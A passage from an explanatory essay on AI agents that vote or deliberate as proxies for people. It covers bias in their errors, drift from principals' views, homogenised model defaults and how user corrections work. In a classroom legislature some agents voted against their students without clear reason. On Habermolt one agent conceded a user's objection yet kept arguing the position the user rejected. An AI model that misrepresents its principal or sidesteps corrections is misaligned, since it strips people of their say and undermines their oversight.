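In the Brazilian study, all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without one. The researchers made these comparisons with models trained on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of liberals and graduates in the data doesn't fully explain the differences. Peng and colleagues' American twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, but across political views they were most accurate for moderates.

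More personal information may narrow these gaps. Fulay and colleagues cite Park's interview-based agents as less biased than models that have only demographic facts. Still, a service with an 80% agreement rate could be right 90% of the time for half its users and 70% for the rest. The second group then has less say in the result, even though everyone formally has one vote. If the two groups also tend to vote differently, the errors will favour one side.

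### Why the direction of errors matters

Suppose 52% of shareholders support a proposal and everyone votes by proxy. If each proxy has a 20% chance of being wrong, whichever side its principal is on, the proxies of 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents vote yes:

0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.512

Expected support falls only slightly, from 52% to 51.2%, because most of the errors cancel. If opponents' proxies are always right but supporters' proxies are still wrong 20% of the time, expected support is 0.52 × 0.8 = 41.6%, and the proposal fails. Yet the agreement rate rises from 80% to 89.6%, because only 10.4% of all votes are wrong.

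| Proxies that vote wrongly | Agreement rate | Expected support | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52.0% | Passes |
| 20% on both sides | 80% | 51.2% | Passes |
| 20% of supporters' only | 89.6% | 41.6% | Fails |
| 5% of supporters' only | 97.4% | 49.4% | Fails |

In the last row, the proxies match their principals more than 97% of the time and still reverse the decision.

Random errors can change the result of a small vote. With 1,000 equal votes, the proposal in the second row would fail about 18% of the time by chance. With 10,000 votes, it would fail roughly one time in 700. Both figures assume that proxies make mistakes independently. If the proxies share a model and its mistakes, adding voters would not help.

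Real models often err in one direction. In Toubia and colleagues' data, about 45% of the participants supported increased deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed them. About 45% of the participants also refused a hypothetical vaccine with a lower risk of death than the disease, but only 4% of the twins did. Peng and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the average human and twin answers on 105 of their 164 outcomes.

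AI voting advice can also favor some parties over others. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them, then asked which party each voter should choose. They compared its answers with those of a standard formula that uses the same information and experts' ratings of the parties' positions to find the closest party. The two agreed for just under 70% of the voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If Gemini had cast the votes, these differences would have shifted the parties' vote shares.

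Errors in individual predictions sometimes largely cancel when the predictions are combined. Gudiño and his co-authors estimated each policy's popularity among 267 participants from the choices of 5% of them. Those choices alone explained about 30% of the variation in popularity between policies. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%, even though many of the individual predictions were wrong.

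A proxy service should therefore publish separate error rates for people who would have voted yes and people who would have voted no. It should also compare total support among a sample of principals with total support among their proxies, because an agreement rate can't replace either measure.

### Proxies for people who don't vote

Many principals with an imperfect proxy would otherwise not vote at all, and missing votes can distort a result as much as wrong ones. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups that make repeated decisions under rules designed to give minorities their turn to win. Each group had 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, and chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. When a voter was absent, a delegate voted in their place, using a statistical model of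 the options that voter had approved before.

Under two of the rules, leaving out absent voters made influence much less equal and made some people wait longer for a decision they approved of. The delegates mostly returned both equality and waiting times to about where they were with full participation, but not when voters missed more than half the rounds, because the delegates then had too few past votes to learn from.

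The simulation makes the delegates' task fairly easy. The voters' preferences never change, and voters value each option by adding up its features, as the delegates' model assumes. Random mistakes in the voters' choices don't favour either side, and members of the majority and minority are equally likely to be absent. There is therefore little reason to expect the delegates' errors to favour one side.

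Majumdar and colleagues tested the idea on real ballots from Aarau. Everyone in the data had voted, so the researchers used survey answers to pick out people who resembled typical non-voters, with few digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. Replacing these people's ballots with AI ones brought the result closer to the original than simply removing them did, particularly under voting rules that share the budget among groups of voters in proportion to their size. The AI ballots matched individuals very poorly, but they could still improve the result because quite different ballots can elect the same projects. A principal who wants a fair result might accept this, though it would be odd to describe the AI ballot as her own.

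People who really stay at home may also differ from voters who merely resemble them, and one side may stay at home more. Return to the proposal with 52% support, and suppose that 30% of supporters and 50% of opponents vote in person. Without proxies, support is 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.24) ≈ 39.4%. Now give everyone else a proxy that is wrong 20% of the time, whichever side its principal is on. Support becomes:

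0.156 + 0.364 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2 ≈ 0.495

That is much closer to the true 52%, but the proposal still fails. Supporters rely on proxies more than opponents do, so more of the errors affect supporters' votes, even though all the proxies are equally accurate.

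## What makes a proxy drift from its principal's views?

A proxy drifts when it used to match its principal's views and no longer does. This can happen because the principal changes, the software changes, or the proxy faces a situation that nobody tested. A proxy that has always voted against the shipping worker's wishes on executive pay hasn't drifted, because it never had her view right. A better interview might fix that error, but drift can still begin the day after the interview.

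### Wrong from the start, or wrong later?

Suppose the worker votes on 50 proposals when she appoints her proxy, and it matches 40 of her votes. A year later she votes on 50 new ones, and it matches 35. The agreement rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, but with samples this small, the typical chance difference between two such rates is about 9 points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.086

Her votes on the new proposals may also be harder to predict. If many of the proposals concern data centres, which her interview never covered, the proxy could do worse even though neither the proxy nor her views have changed.

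Reusing the original 50 proposals is more informative. She votes on them again without looking at her old answers, and so does the proxy. If her answers differ by more than people's usually do on a retest, her views have changed. If the proxy's answers differ although its record is the same, the software has probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. If both repeat their old answers, the new errors come from the new proposals or from the conditions in which the proxy now works.

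A tester can then look for particular causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model default fills a gap in the record | Run the model without her record | The proxy's wrong votes match the model's own |
| Discussion moves the proxy | Have it vote before and after a debate | Its vote is right before the debate and wrong after it |
| She has changed her mind | Ask her the old questions again | Her new answers contradict the record |
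| The wording sways the proxy | Reword a proposal without changing what it would do | The proxy's vote changes and hers doesn't |

### How models fill gaps in the record

No interview covers everything, so a proxy has to guess some of the worker's views from the ones it was told. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of guessing in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. Some of their questions were trivial, such as whether a user would pick a bright orange phone case or a grey one. The prompt for that question described the user's attitude to risk but didn't mention colour. In all 13 models they tested, changing a stated trait such as attitude to risk also changed unrelated choices.

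That may be a reasonable guess when the model has no other information, but the models also guessed when the prompt stated that the user had no preference. In five open-weight models, changing the stated trait shifted the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test cases. Stating a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, reduced that share to 3.6% or less. The models could also report correctly that the user had no preference and then choose as if there were one, so asking a proxy what is in its record wouldn't reveal the problem. If the worker has recorded that she has no view on executive pay, the proxy may still base that vote on her views on jobs. A designer who wants the proxy to abstain should have ordinary software enforce the abstention.

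Models also tend to fill the gaps in much the same way for everybody. Jang and colleagues gave questions from national surveys to 640 simulated Koreans, each with its own life story. Two GPT-6-sol agents of the same sex, age group, education level and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those characteristics. On one question, every agent preferred promoting flexible work to raising parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of real respondents did.

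The answers can also be too decisive. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. In one set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the eight models compared did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Some of this difference is expected, because the human answers came from many people, whereas each model answered the same questions 60 times. The models also rarely used the option of flipping a coin, which is more relevant here because it suggests that a proxy may cast a confident vote where its principal would abstain.

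### Where the sameness comes from

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *post-training*, developers train it on examples of good answers and then, usually, on judgments of which answers are better. They do this to make bad answers rare, but it can also make reasonable minority views rare.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the mathematics for a common method, which maximises a reward while penalising changes from the original model. If answers on one side of a question earn Δ more reward than answers on the other, the ideal result of training is:

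new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model supports emissions targets half the time and a slight majority of raters favour them, which creates a reward gap of 0.5. The trained model then supports the targets 73% of the time with β = 2 and 95% of the time with β = 6, although the split among raters is the same in both cases.

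A proxy may drift from its principal's views when its model's default is too strong for a preference record to override. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of a disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which of two answers expressed it. Extra training on that recognition task raised Llama's ability to follow either side from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same.

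The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so the loss in commercial models is probably smaller. It still suggests a way to check the worker's proxy, which is for her to add an explicit line about executive pay. If the proxy then votes correctly, the problem was a gap in the record; if not, a longer interview won't help.

Researchers disagree about how much of the sameness comes from post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training and measured how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Two finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the original variety. The version that learned step-by-step reasoning from two other models' answers lost most of its variety at that stage, and lost 78% on a set of conversations about contested values. A general-purpose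 version learned from more sources and lost more of its variety later, in training on preferences. Versions that skipped both stages kept 93% on average.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models' favourite answers are already present after pretraining. After they fine-tuned a Llama model with an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model adopted the sandwich comparison only after five to seven repetitions of the example. These results are compatible if pretraining produces the favourites and post-training strengthens them. If so, more varied post-training would reduce the problem but not remove it.

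Human raters may also reinforce a model's most likely answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers the original model was already likely to give, even when other answers are equally correct. Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers, though, and the same paper finds that it can also leave them too varied. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers and AI judges preferred the most common ones. A service that used an AI judge to check its proxies could therefore approve votes that misrepresent people with unusual views.

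### What discussion does to a proxy

A proxy that starts with the right view may move away from it during a debate. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a "default" agent that was told only that it was American. After each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

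The default agent's views hardly changed, while the partisan agents' views moved toward them, even in debates that didn't include the default agent. Republican agents became more moderate when they talked only to other Republican agents, whereas real partisans in a comparable English study became more extreme in like-minded groups.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default by fine-tuning a model on a Republican agent's answers to 100 political questions. This lowered the default agent's rating of racism from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. When they repeated debates on climate change and immigration with a model trained this way, the partisan agents also moved in the Republican direction, although their biographies had not changed. This is good evidence that the default caused the movement. A provider could therefore shift many proxies at once by updating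 the model, without changing anyone's record.

Those models are very old, and later results are more mixed. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent moved toward the neutral agent, while the Democratic one stayed fairly stable. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), agents running on Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward weaker positions when they debated other models, but Grok kept strongly supporting the position it had to defend.

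In Jang and colleagues' experiments with newer models, much of the drift didn't depend on hearing other agents. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's debates ended in much the same place whether the agents began on one side, on the other, or evenly split. The majority usually ended up on the side that most of the agents had chosen in the survey. This would happen if an agent's starting position faded during a long conversation and the model's default took over.

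A one-line reminder of the starting position sharply reduced the movement in all six models. The agents seemed to follow whatever looked like their own earlier words. When Jang and colleagues presented an opposing argument as something the agent had said in its previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. A designer could therefore repeat the worker's position to her proxy before every turn. But if the proxy misstates her view in its opening message, it may then defend the mistake.

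A proxy that never changes its position isn't ideal either, since the worker might have changed her own mind after hearing the port engineer. A tester can check whether a proxy responds to arguments by running the same debate with and without the other participants' messages, as Jang and colleagues did.

### When the principal changes

When the worker's views change and her record doesn't, the agreement rate falls by less than one might expect. If a proxy used to match a share *a* of her yes-or-no votes, and she has since reversed a random share *s* of them, it now matches:

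a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the principal has changed a tenth of her votes, but the agreement rate falls only six points, to 0.74, because some of the proxy's old mistakes now match her new votes. A tester who looked only at the agreement rate would underestimate how much she had changed.

Old answers retain some value. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas of Dutch survey participants from their answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. On regular surveys about subjects such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without personal information and 53.1% with the best version of each person's record. The personas came closest to the overall pattern of answers on subjects where people's answers tend to be stable, such as family, religion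 and political values. But the study didn't compare old records with fresh ones, so it can't show how many of the errors came from people changing.

Software has trouble detecting such changes. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored statement doesn't show whether a preference still holds, so assistants often act on outdated preferences. The paper's system records the evidence for each belief, where the belief applies and its current status, and it outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks. For the worker, such a record might read "opposes targets in shipping, stated in 2026, while she worked there", and her move to a hospital would be a reason to ask her again.

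Updating a proxy's record of its principal's views may not be enough to stop drift. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users who gave an assistant feedback over four months, during which some of their preferences changed. Three of the four memory systems tested did no better than having no memory. Even with the correct preference available, assistants had difficulty departing from their default behavior. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems, which could often recall a user's preference but then failed to act on it. These tests used invented users and concerned personal assistance, but a voting proxy could likewise repeat a mistake after the worker corrects her record.

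### When the wording of a proposal sways the vote

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andy Hall reports that his agent recommended the vote he would have cast on the Microsoft proposal, but recommended the opposite after he altered the proposal's text. This was one person's informal test, so it can't show how often proxies are vulnerable to such changes.

The wording of a proxy's instructions can also affect how it votes. Hall built a second agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, and compared it with ISS on 35 real proposals. With the best instructions, the agent agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time. The rate changed noticeably depending on, for example, whether the instructions emphasised long-term shareholder value or accountability to everyone the company affects. The worker would probably accept either phrase as a fair summary of her views without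 realising that the choice could change her votes.

Even irrelevant details can affect a choice. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between two investment funds for a user with no colour preference. Putting colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the measured effect of the user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

People are sensitive to wording too, so a proxy that reacts to it is unfaithful only where its principal wouldn't have changed her vote. These errors are particularly worrying because they could favor whoever writes the proposal, who usually wants a certain result. Hall recommends tools that warn users when a small change in wording reverses a recommendation. Such a warning would be a good reason for a proxy to consult its principal.

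### A legislature in a classroom

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a simulated legislature in which the Stanford students' agents voted on the three most divisive shareholder proposals from the class's earlier survey. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements or pay other agents for their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote, whatever the agent later decided. Students could read their agents' reasoning as it appeared, but they couldn't redirect an agent or veto its vote.

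One agent voted against its student on every proposal, and another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Neither gave a clear reason. The second student suspected she had told her agent what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way.

The complete failure sounds alarming, but chance could explain it. The agents had matched 62% of their students' votes the week before. If each had a 38% chance of getting any one vote wrong, the chance that it got all three wrong would be 0.38³ ≈ 5.5%, and the chance that this happened to at least one of thirty agents would be:

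1 − 0.945³⁰ ≈ 0.82

So this agent may have been wrong from the start. The three proposals came from the original survey, so the class could have checked by comparing the agents' votes in the legislature with their votes on the same proposals a week earlier. The post doesn't report that comparison.

Deals also make it harder to say what counts as an unfaithful vote, because a vote that can look unfaithful on its own may be part of a trade that serves the principal's preferences. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought this matched his preferences better than anything else the agent did, although the instructors say it may have been a fluke.

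This was a single classroom demonstration with three votes and tokens worth nothing outside the game, so it can't show how often proxies vote against their principals' views.

### Right preferences, weak representation

A proxy can hold its principal's view throughout a discussion and still do little to advance it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this in 5,947 deliberations among agents that represented simulated people. Each group divided a budget among four priorities. On AI and the economy, for example, these were growth, protecting jobs, taxing AI companies and a universal basic income. After each round of discussion, a separate AI agent drafted the group's budget.

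Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a person had wanted beforehand. Suppose the worker wants to give the four priorities 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the differences:

100 − ½(20 + 35 + 5 + 10) = 65

A high score doesn't prove influence, because the others may have already wanted the same things. To address this, the researchers assigned the agents' instructions at random. If people whose agents write long messages end up closer to the final budget on average, the long messages are the likely reason.

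People had more influence when their agents wrote more, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which all the agents ran on Gemini models. The results give an idea of the size of these effects:

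| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Aiming for 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Exaggerating those numbers | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |

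The first two figures assume that the effect is constant across the whole range. They are small in absolute terms but sizable compared with what an agent achieves by taking part. On average, a person's preferred budget was 75.0% similar to their own group's result and 68.8% similar to the results of other groups on the same topic. Having an agent take part therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points, and the length of its messages could change similarity by more than half that amount.

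Honest numbers had more influence than exaggerated ones in the main experiment, and about as much in the Gemini repeat. So the worker would do well to tell her proxy exactly how she wants the money divided.

The people in these deliberations were simulated, and a language model wrote every final budget, so a human chair might reward different behaviour. But the experiment shows a problem that an agreement rate doesn't measure. Even if two proxies matched their principals on every private ballot, the one whose principal asked it to be brief and polite would win less for her. To detect this difference, a tester would have to repeat the discussion with the same preferences but different instructions, then compare the results.

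If every principal told her proxy to write more and concede less, much of the advantage might disappear and the discussions would get longer. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use at any point. A service could also set a fixed message length and rotate the speaking order, so that a principal who doesn't know these tricks is at less of a disadvantage.

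## Do user corrections keep a proxy faithful?

Designers can't prevent every cause of drift, so most designs rely on the principal to read each notice and object to wrong votes, so that her record improves before the next vote. If she skips the notice, misses the mistake or doesn't bother to object, the record stays wrong.

### When the user objects to every mistake

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an assistant around this loop. It could ask a question before acting if it had no relevant note about the user, and it could rewrite its notes if the user complained afterwards. In one test, 40 simulated users made household requests, such as asking for their favourite drink. The researchers let the assistant learn the users' preferences, changed the preferences, and gave it a second period to learn. After each period, they tested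 it on new requests without any feedback:

| Assistant | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from complaints only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the assistant that could only ask beforehand did worse than one with no memory. Once it had recorded with confidence that somebody liked Coke, it did not ask again. It did better in a second test, on online shopping, but still worse than the assistants that learned from complaints.

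Liang and colleagues also consider a proxy that has no gaps in its knowledge but whose principal changes her mind K times. They prove that if she objects to the first mistake after each change, and that objection fixes the record, the proxy makes at most K mistakes. Without such objections, the number of mistakes can keep growing with the number of decisions.

For a worker who changes her mind three times over several hundred proposals, this means at most three wrong votes. But the simulated users objected to every mistake. Someone who asks for Sprite and gets Coke notices immediately, but the worker has to study a proposal to know that her proxy voted wrongly. If she catches only one wrong vote in ten, the proxy will cast about ten wrong votes after each change before she corrects it, or about thirty in all.

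### A correction as evidence

The theory behind learning from corrections comes from *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine work toward the person's goal, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard definition. A human and a robot both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and the human's goal θ. The robot can't observe θ, so it assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities when it sees the human act.

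A robot that is uncertain of its goal has a reason to accept correction. If it were certain, it would learn nothing about the goal from an objection. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes this argument about a robot that a human can switch off, and adds that more uncertainty than necessary makes the robot less useful.

To learn from an objection, the robot also needs a theory of why people object. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice among options, one of which may be to do nothing. If V(c) is how much option c would be worth to a person with a particular goal, the probability that she chooses it is:

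P(c) = exp(βV(c)) / sum of exp(βV) over all her options

When β is 0, she chooses at random. When β is large, she almost always picks the best option.

Suppose the worker's proxy has voted against emissions targets that would cost no jobs. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that she opposes all targets in shipping, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that she opposes only those that cost jobs. Let β be 1, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Correcting the vote is worth 3 to her if she opposes only targets that cost jobs, and −3 if she opposes them all. The formula gives a 95% chance of a correction in the first case and 5% in the second. If she does correct it, Bayes' rule gives:

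P(opposes only targets that cost jobs | correction) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

One correction therefore affects every later vote on which the two hypotheses disagree.

User corrections can work in a fairly complicated setting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they wanted. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke one extra block, it removed the rest. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. But Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the method needs an accurate model of how people behave. That may be harder to get for proxy voting, because a shareholder ignoring an email is harder to interpret than a player breaking a block.

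### When the proxy misreads its principal

A proxy can misread a correction if it assumes that its principal isn't trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a principal might correct a vote she barely cares about because the correction illustrates her rule well.

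Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how serious this kind of misreading can be. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the human wants. One of the human's moves fits both shapes, while another fits only the wrong one. If the robot gives the right shape a probability of b, and takes the human's moves at face value, seeing the shared move raises that probability to at most:

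2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. The human cannot stop the robot in time whenever it begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. A robot that reads the moves as deliberate signals avoids the problem, because a human who wanted the other shape could have chosen the other move. A written objection is more obviously deliberate than a block, but a proxy that treats it as one more piece of data could still let a strong old record outweigh it.

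The true reason may also be missing from the proxy's list of hypotheses, like the union's recommendation in the earlier example. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from the table, so it attributes the push to something else. The paper's remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its hypotheses explain the push, and to learn little from it if none explains it well. A proxy that finds no good explanation for a correction could ask the worker for her reason. The remedy fails when a wrong hypothesis happens to explain the correction well, which becomes more likely as the list of hypotheses grows.

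A proxy can also misread feedback when it is wrong about which responses its principal could give. Suppose a notice lets the worker either accept a vote or reverse it, but she wanted to abstain. If she accepts because that seems less bad, the proxy may record that she agreed with the vote when she didn't. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the worst case, being wrong about a person's options makes a robot learn the opposite of what the person wants.

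A proxy that receives more corrections than another isn't necessarily worse. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent.

### How often must she correct it?

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how much depends on the rate of correction. Suppose that each month a share d of the correct entries in a preference record goes wrong, because the worker changes her mind or the software garbles something. She fixes a share c of the wrong entries. If w is the share that is wrong now, next month's share is:

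w + d(1 − w) − cw

The share stops changing when new errors balance repairs, so that d(1 − w) = cw. Solving for w gives the long-run share of wrong entries:

w = d / (d + c)

With d = 5% and a record that starts out perfect, the results are:

| Wrong entries she fixes each month (c) | Wrong after a year | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 20% |
| 10% | 29% | 33% |
| 2% | 42% | about 71% |
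| None | 46% | 100% |

At 2%, her corrections make little difference in the first year. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of c to d, so halving the rate at which entries go wrong helps as much as doubling the rate of repair. A record of lasting values may therefore need less attention than a list of opinions about particular companies.

A rate of 2% is easy to reach by accident. If the worker looks at a quarter of her record each month, spots 40% of the wrong entries she sees, and reports half of those, and the software correctly applies 40% of her reports, then c is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

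The model treats all wrong entries as equally easy to fix. In practice, the user would fix the obvious ones first, leaving the errors that are hardest to see. The model also counts wrong entries rather than wrong votes, although a single wrong entry about executive pay could cause dozens of wrong votes.

### What happened on Habermolt

The best evidence on whether people correct their proxies comes from Habermolt, the public debate website. When Low and colleagues reported on it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

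A user begins by talking to an agent, which saves what it learns in a free-text memory. When the agent joins a debate on its own, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences from that memory. If the user sends it to a particular debate, it first interviews the user on that topic. The agents propose statements that the whole group might support, and each agent ranks all of them. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If somebody adds a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents look at it.

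Users can edit the memory and the rankings as well as the opinions. Because they are usually absent when their agents act, the site emails them once a week. A language model compares each unreviewed action with the agent's memory and estimates the risk that the action misrepresents the user. The email lists the riskiest action first, with a link to correct it.

Low and colleagues tested whether the agents expressed individual views by measuring how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from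 one model. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions.

Similarity is an indirect measure, since people who really agree should sound alike. Also, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone, and people who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views.

Corrections were rare. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one, and 82% of opinions were never revised. The other 18% is a surprisingly large share for eight people to have revised, but the agents may have made some of those revisions, since their instructions allow them to revise opinions on their own schedule.

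Low and colleagues also looked at 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user made substantial changes by hand. Some users wanted plainer language or a missing consideration. Others softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. The site's instructions may have caused some of these problems, because they told agents not to hedge or present both sides. If so, the designers could fix those problems for all users by changing a few lines of the instructions.

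In one of the three abandoned exchanges, the user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent's rewrite conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. About half of the exchanges followed an email about actions the researchers had picked as likely misrepresentations, so unprompted users would probably complain even less.

The weekly email compares each action with the agent's memory, so it can also miss opinions that repeat an error in that memory. One mistaken line could lead the worker's proxy to vote against every emissions target for years, and the comparison would not move those votes to the top of the email.

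Low and colleagues' test of the final statements has a similar problem. They compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten debates, and asked two AI judges which statement suited each agent's profile and opinion. Habermolt's winning statements scored highest for representing the agents, although they tended to be vague. But the judges didn't consult the users, so a statement could score well by matching views that the agents had wrongly attributed to them.

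### What silence can mean

Some of the 83 users who never revised an opinion may have read what their agents wrote and agreed with it. Others may never have looked, or may have looked without realising that something was wrong. The platform's data doesn't show which users did which. About 8 of 91 users would revise an opinion if agents misrepresented about one user in eleven and every affected user objected, but also if agents misrepresented every user and only about one in eleven checked and objected.

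A proxy that misinterprets silence becomes overconfident. In the earlier example, the worker's proxy gave a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that she opposes all emissions targets in shipping. If it assumes that she reads every notice, and she doesn't object, Bayes' rule raises this to:

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

If she actually reads one notice in ten, she is almost as likely to stay silent when the vote was wrong as when it was right, and the probability should rise only to about 0.72. A few more unread notices would bring the first proxy's estimate close to 1, and it would then have no reason to ask her.

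A service could record whether a user opened the notice, although opening it doesn't mean she thought about it. Habermolt lets users approve an action. Approval is better evidence than silence, but people can click the option carelessly. Held-out answers from a random sample of users would be more informative.

Besides the low stakes that Low and Duys blame, users may stay silent because a correction takes effort now and helps only later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically for systems that try to keep people engaged. For example, a listener may want calm music at work but get drawn into distracting songs. She can teach the system by refusing those songs, but only by giving up some enjoyment now. Shirali proves that users can steer the system only if they plan further ahead than a critical horizon, which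 depends on the type of user. Otherwise, the system steers them toward its own objective. Adding a signal that takes even a little effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, can shorten the critical horizon considerably.

A voting proxy doesn't need to hold anyone's attention, so the result applies only loosely. But if a correction takes the worker four minutes and the benefit is worth half a minute to her on each later vote, it's worthwhile only if she expects more than eight later votes. Clicking a button marked "this isn't my view" would take a few seconds. It would give the proxy less information than an explanation, but it could prompt the proxy to ask about that entry at a better time.

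### What a correction leaves unfixed

When a Habermolt user corrects an agent, the correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects later debates. It doesn't change similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. The user has to find and revise each of those, so users with the most active agents have the most to revise. A shareholder can't change most of a proxy's past votes at all.

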